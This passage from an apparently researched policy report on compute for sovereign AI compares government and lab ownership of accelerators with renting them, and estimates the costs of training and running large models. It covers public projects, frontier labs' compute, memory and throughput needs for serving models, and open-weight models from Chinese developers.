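|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | Abu Dhabi's government | A government department is listed as owner; Oracle runs it | Public bodies and regulated industries | More than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells, installed |
| Adastra2, France | French public research computing bodies (€25 million) | The national agency GENCI owns it; a public computing centre runs it | Academic and industrial researchers, by application | 112 AMD MI300As, installed |
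| 1HealthAI, Spain | The EU, Spain and the region of Galicia ($97 million) | Galicia's public supercomputing centre will run it | Companies and research centres | Planned; type and number unspecified |
| A.X K1, South Korea | Government grants, with SK Telecom paying for the chips | SK Telecom | SK Telecom's consortium; anyone can download the model | Up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s, used for training |
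| African Compute Initiative, South Africa | A grant of 71 million rand (about $4.2 million) | University of Cape Town | African universities and researchers | Planned; type and number unspecified |

Abu Dhabi's project is the largest of these, but its ownership is the hardest to define. The government sponsors the cloud and keeps its data in the emirate, while Oracle, a US company, runs the machines in its own cloud region. In practice, this is close to renting a private section of Oracle's cloud.

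France's Adastra2 is a more conventional public purchase. The government owns the machine, a public centre runs it, and researchers apply for time. It has only 112 accelerators. Spain's 1HealthAI follows the same model, but three levels of government share the cost, and companies will get free support to use it.

South Korea's government helped pay for a model without buying the chips. SK Telecom trained it on between 1,024 and 1,536 H200s for about 73 days, or 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours, at most about as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Any Korean ministry can download and run the 519-billion-parameter model, but SK Telecom keeps the hardware. South Korea also has a public supercomputer with Nvidia chips, which entered the November TOP500 list in 12th place.

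The South African grant would buy at most 160 H100s, with nothing left for servers or electricity. The university hopes to serve about 100 users in the first year and 300 by the third. The chips could make a real difference to researchers who have no accelerators now, but there would be too few to train a leading model.

Together, the three projects with known chips have the computing power of roughly 11,000 H100s, or about 0.05% of the world total at the end of 2025. India has 11 projects, more than any other country, and added four infrastructure programmes in the first half of 2026, including one of its largest AI clusters.

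The European Union's most ambitious plan, to help pay for large computing clusters called "AI gigafactories", has barely started. The European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in June 2025. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), reports that by June 2026 the Commission had still not issued a formal call for proposals and nobody had begun construction. OpenAI's site in Abilene, by comparison, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 by December 2025.

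### What ownership secures

CSET has proposed a framework for judging such projects by why a country wants sovereign AI and which layers of the technology it controls. The main motives are national interest, such as security and economic growth; technological sovereignty, or control over data and infrastructure with less reliance on foreigners; and soft power, including influence over standards and culture. The layers include energy, chips, data centres, models, data and applications, and a country also needs skilled people, money and working institutions. CSET argues that countries have "partial sovereignty", controlling some layers and depending on others for the rest.

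Whether a government needs its own accelerators depends largely on what it wants them for. Singapore has produced language models for Southeast Asia while relying on US and Chinese technology, and the models would have been just as useful if it had trained them on rented chips. A government that wants to keep medical records or military plans away from foreign companies has a much better reason to own the machines. Buying Nvidia chips will only temporarily help a government that wants independence from the United States.

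How long a government can use the accelerators it buys or rents depends on what the US government does. If Washington refused all new licences for a country and told US companies to stop supporting its AI projects, a ministry that rented chips from a US cloud company could lose them almost at once. A machine like Abu Dhabi's could also stop quickly, even though it is on national soil, because its operator is American. Local staff would keep a machine like France's running, but spare parts would become scarce, security faults in the chip makers' software would go unrepaired, and after several years the hardware would be too old for the most demanding work.

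A government that owns its accelerators can keep using them for a time if foreign suppliers cut it off, though having a local operator matters nearly as much as ownership. Both also matter for privacy. Even if Abu Dhabi's data never leaves the emirate, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows US authorities to demand it from American companies that control it. Encryption can reduce this risk if only the customer holds the keys.

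Governments can secure access to models more easily than to chips, because nobody can take back downloaded parameters. Most sovereign model projects that name a base model have adapted a foreign one, usually Meta's Llama. About 40% of model projects now train from scratch, partly because governments fear losing access. Two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, which puts them well behind the leaders, but they can still be useful. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the national model, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted version does this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

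CSET's spectrum is more realistic than a simple choice between dependence and independence, but almost any project counts under it as partial sovereignty, including one that would fail within a day of a dispute. A government would learn more by asking how long each layer would keep working without its foreign supplier. A downloaded model would work indefinitely, an owned accelerator for several years, and a rented one perhaps no longer than the contract's notice period.

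Governments can also turn to Chinese suppliers. CSET notes that Zhipu AI sells foreign governments "sovereign" systems, which combine Chinese models with hardware on the customer's premises. Buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Kenya can keep their data at home, but they depend on China for the technology. Huawei's limited production makes it unlikely that many governments could switch to Chinese suppliers soon.

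### Building or renting?

US policy has given other governments a reason to build. The Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule both extended licence requirements to friendly countries. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) argues that many countries want sovereign AI because they fear that Washington will change the rules or use their dependence as leverage. Meanwhile, the US government is promoting American technology as the way to achieve sovereign AI. CNAS similarly notes that national data centres move the dependence from US cloud companies to US chip companies.

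Public ownership also lets a government decide who gets the compute. Rental prices rose sharply in early 2026, and a university in Cape Town can't outbid a company like Anthropic for rented accelerators. A government can reserve time on a public machine for research that no company would pay for.

One reason to rent accelerators is that data centres take a long time to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large one takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States, compared with 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures are rough medians and exclude early planning. Owners usually install the chips last, so a slow project can still open with new ones, but it gives the country no computing power until then. Each year of delay costs a typical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States about $550 million,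 or 5.5% of its lifetime value.

They conclude that governments should speed up permits and grid connections rather than spend scarce public money subsidising such a profitable industry. This is good advice for a country that wants companies to build data centres there, but less helpful to a health ministry that needs a private cluster, because their model measures investors' returns and leaves out the value of secrecy and guaranteed access.

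Renting in several countries also spreads the physical risk, since a single attack could destroy all the capacity of a government with only one national cluster. Iran's military has publicly threatened AI data centres in the Gulf, including OpenAI's planned site in the Emirates. In the Carnegie model, a prolonged war would cut the returns from an Emirati data centre to 7.8% below those from an American one, mainly through delays, higher building costs and insurance.

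A shortage of skilled staff may be the biggest obstacle to building. All five US agencies that GAO interviewed about their difficulties said they had too few technical experts to buy AI well. Smaller governments will probably find it even harder to hire people who can run thousands of accelerators.

Most governments can combine buying and renting. A few dozen purchased accelerators are enough to run a good open-weight model on confidential data, and a government that staffs the cluster locally can keep it running through a dispute with Washington. Renting is usually the only realistic option for large training runs or access to the best proprietary models. The United States, which has more choice than any other country, already divides its computing in roughly this way.

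## Who can train a frontier model on hardware they own?

Google, Meta and SpaceX own enough accelerators to train frontier models and run the experiments that come first. OpenAI and Anthropic have comparable amounts of compute but rent nearly all of it. A few companies in China and Europe could manage one large training run, though most would have to rent the chips or take them away from other work. Almost no university could manage even one such run.

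### What one large run costs

Suppose a developer wants to train a model using 10^26 arithmetic operations. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which are common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The run then takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

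Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the developer needs about 32,000 H100s.

The 40% is optimistic for some kinds of training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for the early phases of training on H800s and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, when the chips spend much of their time generating text. At 20%, the same run would need 64,000 H100s. A developer with fewer chips can train for longer, but Epoch AI finds that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. A nine-month run at 40% would need about 10,600 H100s.

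The 90-day run takes 69 million chip-hours. Renting the chips would cost between $100 million and $210 million at the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume.

Buying 32,000 H100s would cost much more, about $830 million at $26,000 each. They would draw about 47 megawatts, based on the 1,453 watts per chip in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes loans of $15.2 billion for data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, or $10.6 million per megawatt. At that rate, a building for this cluster would need about $500 million in loans, and more in total because loans rarely cover the full cost. Servers and networking are extra. Electricity would add only about $8 million over 90 days, before cooling, at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

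Nvidia's Jensen Huang has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that rate, the cluster of 32,000 H100s would cost up to $2.3 billion. A buyer today would choose newer chips, which do more computation per watt. About 12,700 of Nvidia's GB200s would match that cluster while drawing 26 megawatts, and would cost up to $1.3 billion at the same rate.

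Many frontier models need less than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less, including some that set new performance records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he credits rapid progress in algorithms. The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the earlier phases, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification on Twitter. Anthropic's largest models may still have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the models.

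OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest training compute estimate in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, according to the statistics website Our World in Data. On the same assumptions, that run would occupy 300,000 H100s, roughly the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, for 90 days. The database has no compute estimate for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, so it may be missing a larger run.

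### Experiments and users

The final training run accounts for a small part of a developer's spending on compute. Before it starts, researchers test ideas at smaller scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs with total spending on compute for research and development (R&D) at three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

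| Developer | Annual R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The 10^26-operation run would cost about $170 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. If the final run took the same share of R&D compute spending as at MiniMax, the developer would spend about $770 million in total. At OpenAI's share, the total would be about $1.8 billion. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final run probably accounts for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

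A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what worked. Denain and Wu call the evidence for this inconclusive, since it covers three companies and has wide error margins. MiniMax's higher ratio fits the idea, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai is also a follower, and its ratio is close to OpenAI's.

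Copying also takes time. A developer that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Developing new methods is taking more compute too. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 training improvements that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3. The compute needed to develop those that took significant resources doubled each year.

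Labs also need accelerators to serve users. About half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to inference. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the other half, which went to R&D, they accounted for only about 5% of the total. A lab with exactly 32,000 H100s could finish the training run, but it would have no chips left for its next experiments or its customers.

### The five largest labs at the end of 2025

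Epoch AI has estimated how much compute each of five frontier labs used for research, training and inference in December 2025. SpaceXAI is the lab formerly called xAI.

| Lab | Compute, median (million H100e) | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
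| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX and outside investors |

Even SpaceXAI had about 19 times as much compute as the 90-day run needs. The ranges for the top four overlap, so their order is less certain than it appears in the table.

The estimate for OpenAI is among the best supported. The company disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The researchers converted these figures into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix. They also made a separate estimate from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion and got 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

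The estimate of Anthropic's compute starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That figure may be biased because it comes from a competitor, and it fits poorly with reported cloud spending. By this account, Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, but it spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less because it uses many of Amazon's and Google's own chips. Physical evidence supports part of the total, since the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e. Anthropic therefore depended on a single Amazon site for roughly two-fifths of its compute.

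For Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, the main uncertainty is how the parent company divides its chips. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 69% were installed and running. The researchers assign 46% of the running chips to DeepMind, or 1.58 million H100e, but say the true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Meta also uses its chips to recommend posts and advertisements, and the researchers assign about half to its lab.

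OpenAI and Anthropic had rented their way to almost half of the five labs' combined compute.

### Buying, leasing and renting in 2026

Both companies have since been adding capacity quickly. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

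Their commitments for later years are much larger. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's compute deals at $517 billion, a figure from The Information, and OpenAI's at $750 billion. Air Street Press counted 26 gigawatts in OpenAI's contracts by July 2026: 10 of Nvidia systems, 10 of custom chips from Broadcom and 6 of AMD chips. That is almost 14 times the power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic had 6 gigawatts by the same count, which leaves out some of its agreements with Amazon and Google. Most of the two companies' contracted capacity had not yet been built.

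A lab that designs or orders a chip may not own it. Under a deal for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, Anthropic gets sole use of new hardware without buying it. AI XPV Platform, a company created for the purpose, is borrowing $34.5 billion from investors. It buys the TPU systems as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the debt.

If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can claim the machines. Broadcom, which profits from making the TPUs, has also agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the protected debt, but wanted 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion, which Broadcom does not protect and which is repaid last.

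Anthropic doesn't own the buildings either. Five project companies own the data centres and lease them to Fluidstack, a cloud company that rents the space to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover some of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme in November 2025, too little to pay for it all from its own income.

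Some owners now rent computing power to their rivals. SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. It agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which held more than half of the computing power at SpaceX's two Memphis sites at the end of 2025. SpaceX plans to expand the other site, Colossus 2, to about 1.4 million H100e, so it has not given up on training its own models.

Meta has added rented computing capacity to the hardware it owns. Its contracts include $14.2 billion with CoreWeave through 2031 and $10 billion with Google over six years. Little of the rented capacity was running at the end of 2025. Unlike OpenAI, Meta could lose every cloud contract and continue training on its own hardware.

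### What a lab gains and risks by owning

Owning is cheaper for a lab that keeps its chips busy. Buying an H100 costs about as much as renting one for 14 months at $2.50 an hour, not counting the server, building or electricity. Large customers pay less to rent, with three-year contracts costing about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour in August 2025, according to SemiAnalysis data that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's cost is under $1 per H100e-hour, because Google designs its own chips and DeepMind pays no cloud company's profit margin. For a lab using a million H100e all year, a difference of 50 cents an hour adds up to $4.4 billion.

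An owner can also decide each day how to divide its chips between research and customers. A lab has less control over machines that a cloud company uses to run the lab's models for the cloud company's customers. OpenAI, for example, could not switch the machines Microsoft used in this way to a training run. Anthropic has another reason to worry about renting, because it rents from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, which all develop competing models. Long contracts protect Anthropic for a time, but a supplier that needs the chips for its own lab may not renew its contract.

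The obvious drawback of owning hardware is the upfront cost. At Huang's upper estimate, building 1.9 gigawatts of capacity like OpenAI's would cost $95 billion, almost six times OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025. The hardware also loses value because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, the same money buys more than twice as much performance after three years.

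Labs also have to order capacity before they know how many customers they will have. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), buying too much cuts into a lab's profit margins, and buying too little leaves it unable to serve its customers. In early 2026 Anthropic had too little capacity, and paying users ran into usage limits and outages.

Renting removes this risk only if the contract is short. Anthropic owes five years of payments on its TPUs whether or not it needs them, so it carries much of an owner's risk. The lenders and Broadcom carry part of the risk that the machines will be worth little if Anthropic fails. An owner with too many chips can rent them out, as SpaceX does. SpaceX had no trouble finding customers in 2026, when chips were scarce, but customers would be harder to find in a glut because other owners would also be trying to rent out their chips.

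### Chinese developers, Mistral and public machines

According to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Chinese and US developers account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. But individual Chinese companies have access to much less compute than the five US labs. The table shows how long various clusters would need for a training run of 10^26 operations if each did nothing else and reached 40% of its peak speed.

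| Hardware | Approximate H100e | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent's 15,000 rented B200s in Japan | 34,000 | 85 days |
| Mistral's cluster in France | 33,000 | 88 days |
| JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany | 23,500 | 4 months |
| The 10,000 H200s that ByteDance had received by August 2026 | 10,000 | 9½ months |
| 160 H100s, the most that South Africa's university grant could buy | 160 | 50 years |

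ByteDance and Tencent also own many slower chips. If all of the roughly 230,000 Nvidia chips that ByteDance ordered in 2024 were H20s, they could complete the run in about 85 days on paper. But ByteDance would have to take them off inference, for which they are better suited, and coordinate seven times as many chips as it would need with H100s. These drawbacks help explain why ByteDance and Alibaba have trained their best models mainly on rented Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Renting 32,000 H100s abroad now requires a US licence, because a cluster that size is about 42 times the November 2026 threshold.

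Developers could also train in-house on Chinese accelerators. Huawei has a data centre of Ascend chips in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If Colossus 2 had already reached its planned size, Horinger would have about 100,000 H100 equivalents, enough to complete the run in a month at 40% of peak speed. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Ascends makes it doubtful that a developer could get close to 40%.

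Smaller Chinese developers are limited by money as well as by chips. MiniMax used only cloud services for R&D, and Z.ai relied mainly on them. MiniMax's R&D compute budget of $141 million would not have paid for one training run of 10^26 operations at $2.50 per chip-hour. Z.ai's budget would have, with about $40 million left for all its experiments. Both companies have raised money on the stock market since then, so they may now afford more.

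Mistral, a French developer, has the best claim to independence outside the United States and China. Its cluster of 13,800 Nvidia Blackwell chips, called Bruno, began operating in 2026. Bruno is just large enough for the 90-day run, but Mistral would have to stop other work on it or rent more chips elsewhere. Air Street Press counts clusters by owner or operator, so Mistral may not own all the hardware. Either way, it could train a model about as large as many of Anthropic's by this measure, but finding the compute for the experiments would be harder.

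JUPITER is also large enough in theory, but its operators would have to reserve the whole machine for four months, and many scientists share it. Governments have announced bigger projects, including a South Korean programme for 260,000 Blackwell chips. At the B200's speed, those chips would provide about 590,000 H100e, nearly as much as SpaceXAI used in late 2025. But as of July 2026, roughly 80% of the newest Nvidia systems that Air Street Press tracks worldwide had only been announced, and less than 5% were running.

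University researchers mostly work with much less computing power. Air Street Press projects that AI papers in 2026 will mention the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, about seven times as often as Nvidia's standalone Blackwell data-centre chips. Papers usually lag behind new hardware, and mentions don't measure how many chips a group used. But a laboratory that relies on gaming cards would need thousands of times more computing power to train a frontier model.

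A university can instead start with an open-weight model and train it further. Judging by Kaplan's data, this later training can improve a model a lot. Three versions of Claude Sonnet performed almost equally after the first phase of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, and Radar Digital attributes such gains to reinforcement learning. But Anthropic had far more compute for that work than any university. Anyone who starts from another developer's model also still depends on that developer for the most expensive part of the training.

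Developers therefore fall into roughly three groups, if training at the frontier means paying for the experiments as well as the final run.

| Access to frontier training | Developers |
|---|---|
| In-house | Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI; Microsoft and Amazon also own enough chips |
| Only with rented or leased hardware | OpenAI and Anthropic; Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, if they can get enough capacity abroad |
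| Neither, on known resources | MiniMax and Z.ai on their 2025 budgets, nearly all universities, most state programmes |

Mistral falls between the groups, because it can do a large training run in-house but probably not the research that a frontier lab does around it. Anthropic could also become harder to place, because once its leased TPUs are running, it will have sole use of more than a million H100e that it doesn't own.

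## Who can run a model on their own machines?

One server with eight of the newest accelerators can run an open-weight model that is a few months behind the best closed ones. The chips cost roughly $320,000, so a company, a ministry or a university laboratory can afford to run a model that only a handful of developers can train. Smaller models run on a single chip. A buyer needs enough chips to hold the model in memory, and may need more depending on the number of users.

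### How much memory a model needs

A model's parameters, or weights, take up

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

A model with one trillion parameters needs 1,000 gigabytes (GB) of memory at 8 bits per parameter, or 500 GB at 4 bits. Eight H200s hold 1,128 GB and eight H100s hold 640 GB, so the H200s can store the model at either precision but the H100s only at 4 bits. A 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB at 16 bits, which fits on two H100s, or 70 GB at 8 bits, which fits on one.

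Each conversation also needs memory for its intermediate results. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, each token of text adds about 164,000 numbers, or 0.33 megabytes at 16 bits, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes 2.6 GB. An H100 that holds the 8-bit model has 10 GB left, enough for three such conversations. Two H100s together have room for about 34.

Working memory helps explain why official hardware requirements exceed the size of the weights. The *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* covers a one-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The smallest cluster it lists for 8-bit weights and texts of up to 128,000 tokens has 16 H200s or H20s, although the weights alone would fit on eight H200s.

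Kimi K2 and most other large open-weight models use a design called mixture of experts, which splits much of the model into many small groups of parameters, called experts. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.78 trillion parameters but uses only about 103 billion of them for each token. In most layers, it selects 16 of 896 experts per token. At two operations per parameter, K3 needs about 206 billion operations per token, instead of the 5.6 trillion it would need if it used every parameter.

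This design saves arithmetic but not memory, because all the experts have to stay loaded in case the next token needs different ones. If 100 users each generate a token at the same moment, and the choice of experts is random, about 84% of the experts in a layer will be in use. AMD (2026) calculates that K3's weights take up 1,560 GB, with most stored at 4 bits and some at 16.

Eight B200s have 1,536 GB of memory, slightly too little to run Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, therefore gives a minimum of sixteen B200s or eight B300s, which have more memory each.

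K3 uses working memory much more efficiently. Based on AMD's figures, a million-token conversation takes about 14.5 GB on each chip at 8 bits per number. With Llama 3's design, it would take more than 160 GB in total.

### One user or many

The memory does not have to be on an accelerator. *Homelabber's second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* (Downing, 2026) describes a hobbyist who runs K3 on a home server with two gaming cards and a large amount of cheaper, slower memory. The server produces 3.11 tokens a second. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes nearly three minutes, and if K3 first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the user waits almost an hour.

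Accelerators make Moonshot AI's K3 model usable. In July 2026, a user reported on the company's page at Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, that K3 ran at 16.8 tokens a second on sixteen H200s. The vLLM team measured 111 tokens a second on eight GB300s. Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together, raised this to 331. The H200 user attributed much of the difference in speed to the H200s' lack of circuits for 4-bit numbers, which means they must convert K3's weights before using them.

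When it batched many requests together, vLLM reached more than 2,000 tokens a second per GB300. At that rate, eight chips would produce over 140 times as much text as they do for a single user, but batching slows each user's answers. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists K3's throughput on B300s as 6,083 tokens a second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens a second, and 2,027 when each gets 200. These totals may include input tokens as well as output tokens.

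Moonshot recommends at least 64 closely linked chips for serving K3 efficiently. With that many, each chip stores only a few experts and applies them to tokens from many more users. According to 字母榜's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026), an article on the cost of running open-weight models in China, 64 B200s would cost 25.6 million yuan (about $3.8 million), not counting the rest of the system.

### An office, a ministry and a consumer product

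Suppose an office has 100 staff, a ministry has 10,000 and a consumer product has 100 million daily users. If 10% of the staff and 1% of the consumers are waiting for an answer at the busiest moment, the office has 10 simultaneous users, the ministry has 1,000 and the consumer product has one million.

We assume that each user in an ordinary chat receives 12 tokens a second, about twice reading speed. In September 2025, Nvidia published results for serving DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, online. An H200 produced 556 tokens a second, and a GB300 produced 2,907.

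Agents need far more computing power, because they repeatedly send the model long histories of their work. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of coding agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Requests average about 27,000 tokens of input. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) reports that at the lowest level of service, 20 tokens a second per agent, a GB300 in a 72-chip rack supported 57.5 agents, while an H200 supported only 1.4.

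| Peak users | Chat, H200s | Chat, GB300s | Agents, H200s | Agents, GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office: 10 | 8 | 4 | 8–16 | 4 |
| Ministry: 1,000 | 22 | 5 | 710 | 18 |
| Consumer product: 1 million | 22,000 | 4,100 | 710,000 | 17,000 |

The office needs enough chips to hold the model in memory, even though its chat users would need less than a quarter of one H200's throughput. The ministry can serve a hundred times as many chat users with only one more GB300, though in practice it would want a second server in case the first failed. At $40,000 per chip, the ministry's 18 GB300s for agents would cost about $720,000, and the consumer company's 17,000 would cost about $700 million, before servers, buildings and power.

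These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three. K3 uses nearly three times as many parameters per token as DeepSeek-R1, so its chat service would need roughly three times the hardware. The agent figures also overstate the H200's disadvantage, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 system for the test, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s itself and warns that they may have more room to improve.

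Software can change such results within weeks. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) found that AMD's MI355X generated only one or two tokens a second per user when DeepSeek V4 came out. AMD's engineers increased its throughput more than 100-fold in 26 days.

### Which models can customers install?

The strongest open-weight models in late 2026 come from China. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model is K3 with much more reinforcement learning and the same number of parameters. It ranked first among open-weight models but 13th overall on Agent Arena, which ranks models based on users' real sessions with agents (问舟, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 2026).

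How far Kimi K3.1 Pro lags behind closed models depends on the test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Developers choose which results to advertise, so broader comparisons are a better guide. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months that year on its index of general capability.

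The gap is wider in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

A lag of a few months matters little for much office work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue growth. By contrast, they say, nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement in early 2025.

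Some closed models can also run on a customer's premises. Google announced in 2025 that it would offer Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud, which organisations can install in their own data centres and can keep disconnected from the internet. OpenAI agreed the same year to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Both companies can also deploy AI on the US Defense Department's classified networks.

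These arrangements keep the customer's data on site, but the developer still controls the model it licenses to them. It can set conditions on the model's use, as Anthropic did with the US government, or decline to supply the next version. An open-weight model also has a licence, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists one specific to that model, but Moonshot has no technical way to switch off a downloaded copy.

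### Older, export-limited and Chinese chips

A customer who can't buy the newest accelerators can often use a larger number of older ones instead. The table shows how many of each are needed to hold just the model's weights. In practice the number is higher, because running the model also takes working memory and chips are usually grouped in eights.

| Chip | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | One trillion parameters at 8 bits | Kimi K3 |
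|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 80 | 2.0 | 13 | 20 |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 | 4.0 | 11 | 17 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 | 4.8 | 8 | 12 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 | 8.0 | 4 | 6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 | 4.0 | 7 | 11 |

The A100 is still adequate for a medium-sized model. Two of them can read the 140 GB of 16-bit weights in a 70-billion-parameter model in 35 milliseconds, so one user could get up to 29 tokens a second, several times faster than a person reads.

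The H20 is competitive for large models. Twenty-four H20s have as much memory as eight B300s and 1.5 times the total bandwidth. At the 2024 price of about $12,500 per H20, they would have cost roughly the same as the B300s. Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a model writes answers, so the H20s might keep up at that task, although they lack 4-bit arithmetic and have to exchange data among three servers.

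The H20s are much slower than the B300s at reading prompts. K3 needs about 5.6 × 10^15 operations to read an average agent request of 27,000 tokens. At 40% of peak speed, that takes two seconds on all 24 H20s and 0.4 seconds on the eight B300s. A single user would hardly mind the delay, but requests from hundreds of agents would form a queue.

Software can narrow this difference by storing the parts of a prompt that the model has already processed. Moonshot has also written faster code for K3's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the earlier text. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026), a report for the business news outlet Yicai, says that on the H20, this code processes prompts 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as a baseline.

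Huawei's Ascend chips have also become a realistic option for inference, where their record is much better than in training. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software could run them properly at launch. Shan and colleagues report that V4 worked on Ascends at launch and that DeepSeek has since run part of its paid service on them.

V4's design helps because it cuts the working memory needed for a million-token conversation about 50-fold. Huawei also sells the 950 in a 64-chip system. A commentator quoted in 华尔街见闻's *SemiAnalysis：Kimi K3将需要更多的GPU、HBM、DRAM和网络* (2026) thinks this system could meet Moonshot's recommendation for K3. Shan and his co-authors had not yet published a direct comparison of the Ascend's throughput with Nvidia's, so it is unclear how many Ascends it takes to replace one B300 in practice.

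### What export controls can still limit

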